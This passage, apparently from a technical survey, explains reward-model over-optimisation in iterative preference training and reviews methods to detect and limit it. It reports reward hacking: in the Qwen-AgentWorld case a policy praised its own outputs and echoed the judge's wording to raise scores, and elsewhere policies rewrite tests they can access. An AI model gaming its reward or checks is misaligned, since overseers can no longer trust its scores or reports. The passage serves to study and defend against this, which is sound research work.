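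| Policy | Judge | Lead of direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with direct judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. Averaging each run's five best checkpoints gave the same seven wins, so the result does not depend on one unusually high score. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct judges.

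Accuracy was a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy, even among versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. Larger policies peaked earlier when a reasoning judge of this size labelled the data. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, in which case they need more frequent checks.

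Larger judges generally gave better results, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4B-parameter policy, the 14B direct judge did best, although the 8B reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14B reasoning judge.

The experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and either could explain the result. The gold judge is a learned model that answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct judges. It was trained on votes on human stories, and nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against those of human readers. Each setting had only one policy run, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not variation between runs.

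In a small follow-up, a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies from two of the settings and chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). The interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the follow-up neither confirms nor contradicts the main result. The firmer lesson is that a developer should try candidate labellers in short training runs and judge the resulting policies, because ranking labellers by test accuracy can give the wrong order.

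### The implicit score as a monitor

A DPO policy's implicit score takes little extra compute, but it is a poor monitor for over-optimisation because DPO training raises it directly and it generalises poorly to unfamiliar answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with separate reward models trained on the same preference pairs, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The separate model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on test pairs from the same source as the training data, and in over 90% on pairs from other sources. The implicit score's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

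The difference also affected training. After one round of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy had an AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. Two further rounds from that policy raised the win rate to 13.9% when the data were labelled with the separate reward model, and to 11.1% when they were labelled with the implicit score.

These results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose separate reward model also scored new answers more accurately.

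In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. The two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that the implicit score relies more on superficial cues in the individual tokens. Rewording an answer can therefore change its score even if the meaning stays the same. This is a serious fault in a monitor, since over-optimisation often changes the wording first.

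### Tracing a habit to its cause

Once a developer has found a habit, such as a favourite word, the next step is to find out which part of training encourages it. OpenAI's investigation of its models' creature words used a simple comparison, which other developers can repeat:

1. Take answers generated during training and mark those that show the habit.
2. Within each prompt, compare the average reward of the answers with the habit and those without it, since scores are not comparable across prompts.
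3. Repeat this for every reward that training used, to find the one that favours the habit.
4. Remove the habit from some answers, add it to others, change nothing else and score them again.
5. If possible, train a policy without the suspected reward and check whether the habit still grows.

The edits in step 4 matter because better answers may happen to contain the habit more often. If lively answers score well and often mention goblins, the word will correlate with higher rewards even if it has no effect on the reward itself. Training on the reward would still make the word more common.

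A small reward advantage can spread a habit, because the advantage compounds when the developer replaces the reference model every round. With an advantage equal to β, a habit in 2% of otherwise similar answers can rise to 5%, 13%, 29% and 53% over four rounds. At 5%, the habit might go unnoticed in a word count, but the reward comparison can reveal the advantage before the first update. The comparison would not detect a habit that spreads without being rewarded, for example through reused answers in the fine-tuning data.

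Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) takes a more general approach to such investigations. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Explanations of why a model acquired a trait have mostly been qualitative, which makes rival explanations hard to test against each other. Measuring the pressures lets researchers compare these explanations on a common basis, and a developer who knows which pressure is responsible can change that part of training instead of suppressing the symptom. Apollo Research and its co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups, but it would need a separate test on iterative DPO.

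### Reading four rounds together

The following table uses invented numbers to describe a loop with a frozen reward model, where each round starts from the latest policy. An independent judge compares the policy with the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts, and the last column counts distinct answers among 16 samples per prompt.

| Round | Proxy score | Independent win rate | KL this round | KL from start | Average words | Distinct answers |
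|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | – | 0 | 210 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 58% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 225 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 63% | 2.5 | 10 | 245 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 64% | 2.5 | 22.5 | 315 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 58% | 2.5 | 40 | 430 | 4 |

The developer should stop after round three and keep the policy from round two. In round three, the proxy score rose as much as before, but the win rate rose only one point. That gain may not be real, since the margin of error is about three points. Meanwhile, the answers became 29% longer and less varied, with the number of distinct answers falling from 11 to 7.

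The proxy score and the KL divergence per round don't reveal over-optimisation, because both look the same in every round. The total divergence more than doubled in round three, but it had quadrupled in round two, when the answers were still improving.

If the developer continued to round four instead of stopping, the win rate would fall by six points, more than chance would easily explain, and the policy would be no better than it was after round one. Waiting for this decline would also require another round of generation and training.

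The right decision would have been different if round three had produced different results. If length and variety had stayed steady, the developer could have collected more comparisons before deciding, since a one-point gain might be a real but slower improvement. If the proxy score had also levelled off, it would have made more sense to try new prompts than to look for reward-model errors. If the round-three policy had clearly beaten the round-two policy on answers of equal length, the extra words would have been less of a concern, but the loss of variety would still have needed attention.

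## Limiting over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by changing the training objective, the reward model, the step from one round to the next, or the data. Most methods make the policy depend less on a flawed reward score without making the score more accurate. Correcting the score requires information from outside the loop, such as new human comparisons or an answer key.

### KL penalty and early stopping

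The KL penalty subtracts β × log 100, or about 4.6β, from the reward for an answer that is a hundred times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

The right β depends on how wrong the reward model is. In the earlier example, the reward model scores only length, and quality peaks once average length has risen by 2 standard deviations. If the reference model stays fixed, training settles at a rise of 1/β standard deviations. With β = 0.5, it settles at the peak. With β = 1, it stops halfway to the peak and achieves three quarters of the possible gain. With β = 0.25, it goes so far that quality returns to its starting level. The reward model's scores don't show which of the three values is right, so the developer needs an independent measure of quality to choose.

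Early stopping also requires an independent score. The developer saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one that scores highest. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty achieved no more than early stopping would have.

A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent useful learning. Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO on a single reward model with 25% of its training labels wrong. Over-optimisation disappeared only at β = 0.2, where the final gold reward was well below what weaker penalties achieved. As described earlier, the penalty also cannot contain heavy-tailed errors, and it does not limit the total distance the policy can move if the developer replaces the reference model every round.

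### Imitating the chosen answers

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, which leaves room for answers that no labeller has judged. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a term that pulls the policy back towards the chosen answers:

loss = DPO loss + ηβ × average of −log π(chosen)

They call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and set η to 0.005. Their smallest example has three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which *a* beats *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of *b* is zero. A policy that gives *a* and *c* a probability of 0.5 each meets that condition, although *c* is the worst answer. With the extra term, the loss reaches its minimum only when the probability of *a* is one.

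Pang and colleagues had used nearly the same term to keep correct solutions from becoming less probable. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. They look for the policy that does best under a worst-case reward model, one that fits the comparisons reasonably well but scores the policy's answers as low as that fit allows, relative to baseline answers. A policy that relies on answers the comparisons do not cover does badly under such a reward model. Under certain conditions, this search has the same solution as minimising the loss above, with the chosen answers as the baseline.

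The measured gains were small. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 54% to 46% for another. Each comparison used only 150 held-out prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points. AlpacaEval win rates rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO had a clearer effect on the probability of the chosen answers, which fell much less during training.

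The term adds almost no computation, but it raises the probability of whatever answer the labeller chose, including a wrong one. It also may not provide the promised protection. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, point out that the guarantee relies on a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and they construct a case where the method fails without it. In their example, two reward models fit the data equally well but disagree about which of two rare answers is excellent and which is worthless, and no comparison includes either answer. The policies derived from these reward models give the compared answers identical probabilities, so the extra term has the same value for both policies, and training can end with the one that favours the worthless answer.

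### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence:

D = ½ × average over π₀ of (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) − 1)²

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. If the reference model writes an answer once in a million times and the policy writes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared is 50.

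This strictness matters because the chi-squared divergence limits how wrong the reward model can be about the policy's answers. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the reward model's score differences on pairs that the reference model wrote. If the policy writes one answer of each pair instead, a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) limits the average error to:

√(1 + 2D) × ε

In the example, the average error is at most about ten times ε. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a limit, so Kwa and colleagues could construct policies that stay close to the reference model and still receive enormous false rewards.

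The resulting method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x). It also clips the difference between the two answers' terms. If rewards span a range of R, an answer can become about exp(R/β) times as probable under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β times as probable under the new penalty.

Suppose the reference model produces some answer once in 10,000 times, a reward model wrongly gives that answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy under the KL penalty produces the overrated answer 69% of the time, while the best policy under the χPO penalty produces it 0.09% of the time. The drawback of the χPO penalty is that the rate would also be 0.09% if the answer really were better than the rest.

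For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, Huang and colleagues prove that the χPO policy is nearly as good as any policy whose answers the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee. They also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee when preferences need not follow this model, and say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data.

Their main guarantee covers one round on a fixed dataset, and the protection weakens over repeated rounds. If the same reward model labels every round and the developer replaces the reference model each time, the probability of the overrated answer in the example rises from 0.09% after one round to 0.8% after two and 7% after three. Keeping the original reference model would hold it at 0.09%.

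### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward limits how much an extreme score can count. Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that passes the score through the same function as the Bradley-Terry model:

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer))

Raising an answer's score from 0 to 1 point above the reference answer's adds 0.23 to this reward. Raising it from 4 to 5 points above adds only 0.01, so training gains little by pushing already high scores higher. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 also removes the worst effect of heavy-tailed scores, because a policy that changes 1% of its answers can raise its average reward by at most 0.01, however highly the reward model scores them.

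Bounding the reward takes little compute, but it does not change the order of the answers, so an overrated answer still ranks above a better one. Best-of-n selects the same answer, and a DPO pair made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers stays the same. Bounding can therefore help reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward, but not an iterative DPO loop that uses only the ranking.

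### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

In the following example, three reward models score answer A, which is short and correct, and answer B, which is long and evasive. Each score is again the answer's lead over a fixed reference answer.

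| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The mean selects B because model 1 overrates it so strongly. The lowest score and the mean with the variance penalty both select A. If all three models overrated long answers and gave B scores of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, all three rules would select B. If B were instead an excellent answer in a style unfamiliar to models 2 and 3, both cautious rules would wrongly select A from the scores in the table.

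In best-of-n tests, all three rules gave a higher final gold reward than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the two cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 removed it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong.

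Coste and colleagues conclude that such combinations of reward models practically eliminate over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies could still exploit errors the models shared. Their set-ups help explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to measure success, and they added label errors at random. Their labels therefore contained no systematic bias, such as a preference for length, that all five reward models could learn. Human comparisons do contain such biases, so Eisenstein and colleagues' finding is more likely to hold in practice.

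Running five reward models on every answer also takes five times as much scoring. Averaging their weights avoids this:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of them. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this method for reward models in 2024. It works only if the models started from the same pretrained weights, which also makes shared errors more likely, and it removes the disagreement between models that could have served as a warning. Over four rounds, neither averaging weights nor combining scores clearly beat using the latest reward model in the smaller of the two sizes that Wolf and colleagues tested.

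### Correcting the reward model

Retraining the reward model on labelled answers from the current policy addresses its errors directly, and this reduced over-optimisation in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. The main drawback is the need for new labels. Gauthier and colleagues also showed that the corrections can arrive too late.

A developer can instead search for errors before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide a search for answers that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, has four steps:

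1. **Select pairs.** Take the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Earlier work suggests that these have the greatest influence on what it learns.
2. **Write misleading answers.** Have a well-trained policy write a new answer to each prompt, but at every token pick, from its most likely options, one that leads to a low score. Then have a policy trained on reversed preferences write another answer, this time picking tokens that lead to a high score.
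3. **Keep the failures.** Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the pair's original rejected answer. Keep a new bad answer only if it scores above the original chosen one.
4. **Retrain.** Pair each failure with the original answer it should have beaten or lost to, add these pairs to the training data, and train a new reward model.

In the search for low-scoring good answers, the chosen token should minimise:

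r(x, text so far) − α log π(token)

The second term keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, but that would favour unlikely tokens when α is positive.) Reward models are trained on complete answers, so the score of unfinished text only roughly predicts the score of the finished answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about harmful requests, where it enlarged the training data by about 10%. A language model then altered the test answers by adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. All of these changes except capitalisation reduced the accuracy of REFORM reward models less than that of ordinary ones. In their 2026 version, robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs these differences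 could be due to chance. Policies trained with REFORM reward models were about as harmless as those trained with ordinary ones, or slightly more so.

REFORM's weak point is how it labels the pairs it adds: it counts a new answer as good or bad depending on whether a well-trained or a badly trained policy wrote it. If the well-trained policy sometimes writes harmful answers, retraining teaches the reward model to score them highly. Both policies also come from the original comparisons, so without human checks the procedure only applies the information in those comparisons to new wording. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers that the search finds, which would make the search an efficient way to choose what they label. They also say that the search cannot find every failure. They ran it once, before training a policy, and did not repeat it as the policy changed.

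### Restarting and merging policies

In a four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, restarting every round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, but it means training the policy again each round. A less drastic option is to change the reference model more slowly. Fu and Xue describe a 2024 method called TR-DPO. Its gentler version moves the reference model's weights only part of the way towards those of the current policy.

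Their own method, TPMM-DPO, merges the policies from all rounds so far into the next reference model:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

Here θ₀ to θ_T are the weights of the successive policies, and the shares α add up to 1. The method keeps the policies fixed and learns only the shares, by minimising:

−log σ(β × (log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected))) − λ × entropy of the shares

The first part favours mixtures that prefer the chosen answers, and the second stops the mixture from collapsing onto a single policy. The extra training learns only one number per policy, its share of the mixture, but the developer has to store every policy and run the merged model to learn these shares.

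The table shows win rates against the supervised model after three rounds, for different shares of reversed labels.

| Reference model | None | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Learned merge | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels reversed, merging turned the decline in the third round into a further gain. With 50%, it made little difference, and with 70%, it slowed the damage but did not stop it.

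Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to fewer label errors accumulating. That cannot be the whole explanation, because merging gained almost seven points even when every label was correct. With 10% of labels reversed, simply averaging the weights of past policies reached 63.7%, so more than half of the gain at that level came from learning the shares. The result was also sensitive to λ, as the win rate was 63.0% without the entropy term, and the reported 68.4% comes from the setting that scored best of six on the same measure.

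The labels in the experiment came from the same reward model that served as the gold standard, so the experiment tests random label errors, not a policy exploiting a flawed score. A merged reference should still slow exploitation because it keeps some of the starting policy. But if every round moves the policy in the same wrong direction, the average of the rounds will also be shifted in that direction.

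### Penalising length in iterative DPO

When a developer knows which feature a reward model overrates, the loss can correct for it directly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, do this for length. Their method, iLR-DPO, adds the difference in length, in tokens, to the quantity inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

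The added term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. Suppose α = 0.02 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The term is then +2, so at the start of the round the loss is already small and the pair has a weight of 12% instead of the usual 50%. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 88%. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

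The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral for three rounds, with labels from a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used existing answers and no length penalty. Answer lengths in the table are in characters.

| | AlpacaEval win rate | Before length correction | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
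| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, answers became nearly three times as long, and the benchmark's length correction lowered the win rate by 12 points. With the penalty, length stayed almost constant while the win rate kept rising. Training for more passes over the first round's data brought no comparable gain.

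Other tests were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, one round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%, compared with 20.7% for three rounds of iLR-DPO and 18.1% for three rounds without the penalty. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 72.0% for the starting model to 65.8% after the third round. The penalty controlled the length of the answers but not the other effects of repeated training. GPT-4 ranked the answers used to train the reward model, and a GPT-4 model judged AlpacaEval, so the reward model and the judge may share preferences other than length.

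A length penalty cannot distinguish useful detail from padding, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. DICE corrects for length in the labels and iLR-DPO does so in the loss, but both require someone to decide how long answers should be. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 2,000 characters because leading models on the benchmark averaged that length.

### Filtering and mixing the data

A developer can also remove a known habit from the data before the next round. The simplest method is to delete every answer that contains it, as OpenAI did when it filtered creature words from its training data. This also discards good answers, including some that use a filtered word legitimately.

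For preference pairs, it is enough to stop a habit, such as overusing a phrase, from predicting which answer was chosen. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 pairs, a phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 240 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 60. Training on this set encourages the policy to use the phrase. Dropping 180 of the 240 pairs at random, or 18% of the data, removes the imbalance. This works only for habits that someone has noticed, and the policy may switch to a similar phrase that the filter does not cover.

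A more general approach is to mix in labels that the policy cannot influence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a case where a rule-based check helped against an unusual trick. The team trained a language model to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions, such as the text a terminal would display after a command. A second language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and format.

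During reinforcement learning, the policy began to add praise for itself to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The scores had a fixed maximum, so bounding the reward did not prevent this over-optimisation.

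The team made three changes. For some tasks, a program checked the prediction and returned zero or full marks, which praise could not affect. The judge's marks carried nine times the weight of the program's result. The judge also had to require an exact match wherever the real response was fully determined, so praise in those places earned nothing. The software passed the judge only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning.

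The 9-to-1 ratio suggests that the program's result was not enough by itself to deter self-praise. If the ratio is a weighting and the maximum is 25, a wrong prediction whose self-praise raises the judge's total to 20 would score 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18. An honest, correct prediction that gets 15 from the judge would score only 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16. Self-praise could therefore still raise a wrong prediction above a correct one until the judge stopped rewarding it, so the requirement for an exact match probably mattered at least as much as the program's result. The team introduced the changes together, so their effects are hard to separate.

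Rule-based checks also have blind spots. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that rewarding only the final result can encourage guessing and invented reasoning. In programming tasks, a policy with access to the tests may rewrite them. Such checks are most useful alongside labels with different weaknesses, such as human judgments of a sample of the answers that passed.

### What the methods can achieve

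The table shows what outside information each method adds to the loop and how far researchers have tested it. Reinforcement learning with a continuously updated policy counts as one round.

| Method | New outside information | Rounds tested |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with a fixed reference | none | one |
| Imitation of chosen answers | none | one; four with an answer key |
| Chi-squared penalty | none | one |
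| Bounded reward | none | one |
| Mean or lowest of several scores | none | one; four |
| Averaged reward-model weights | none | four |
| Retraining on current answers | new labels | three; four |
| REFORM | none, unless people check the answers | one |
| Restart from the supervised model | none | four |
| Merged reference model | none | three |
| Length penalty in iterative DPO | one known bias | three |
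| Rule-based checks in the reward | the rules | one |

Methods that add no new information can still improve the final policy. Coste and colleagues, for example, obtained higher gold rewards with such methods. These methods steer the policy away from answers on which the existing information is unreliable, but they cannot identify which of those answers are good. New labels can help identify them, but only for the kinds of answer the labels cover.

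The two approaches work better together. A penalty keeps the policy from moving far between corrections, so new labels can take effect before the policy reaches answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. In the length example, a loop with retraining and small steps approaches the best length gradually. If the first step were 5 standard deviations instead of half of one, quality would fall below its starting level before the first correction.

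Even methods that add no new information require someone to choose a setting, such as β or λ, and the proxy reward cannot show which value is best. A developer with only 1,000 human comparisons per round therefore has to divide them between retraining the reward model and measuring whether the policy is still improving. The same comparisons should not be used for both, because the measurement would no longer be independent. An equal split would leave 500 for measurement, enough to detect a fall of five or six points in the win rate but not a fall of two points.
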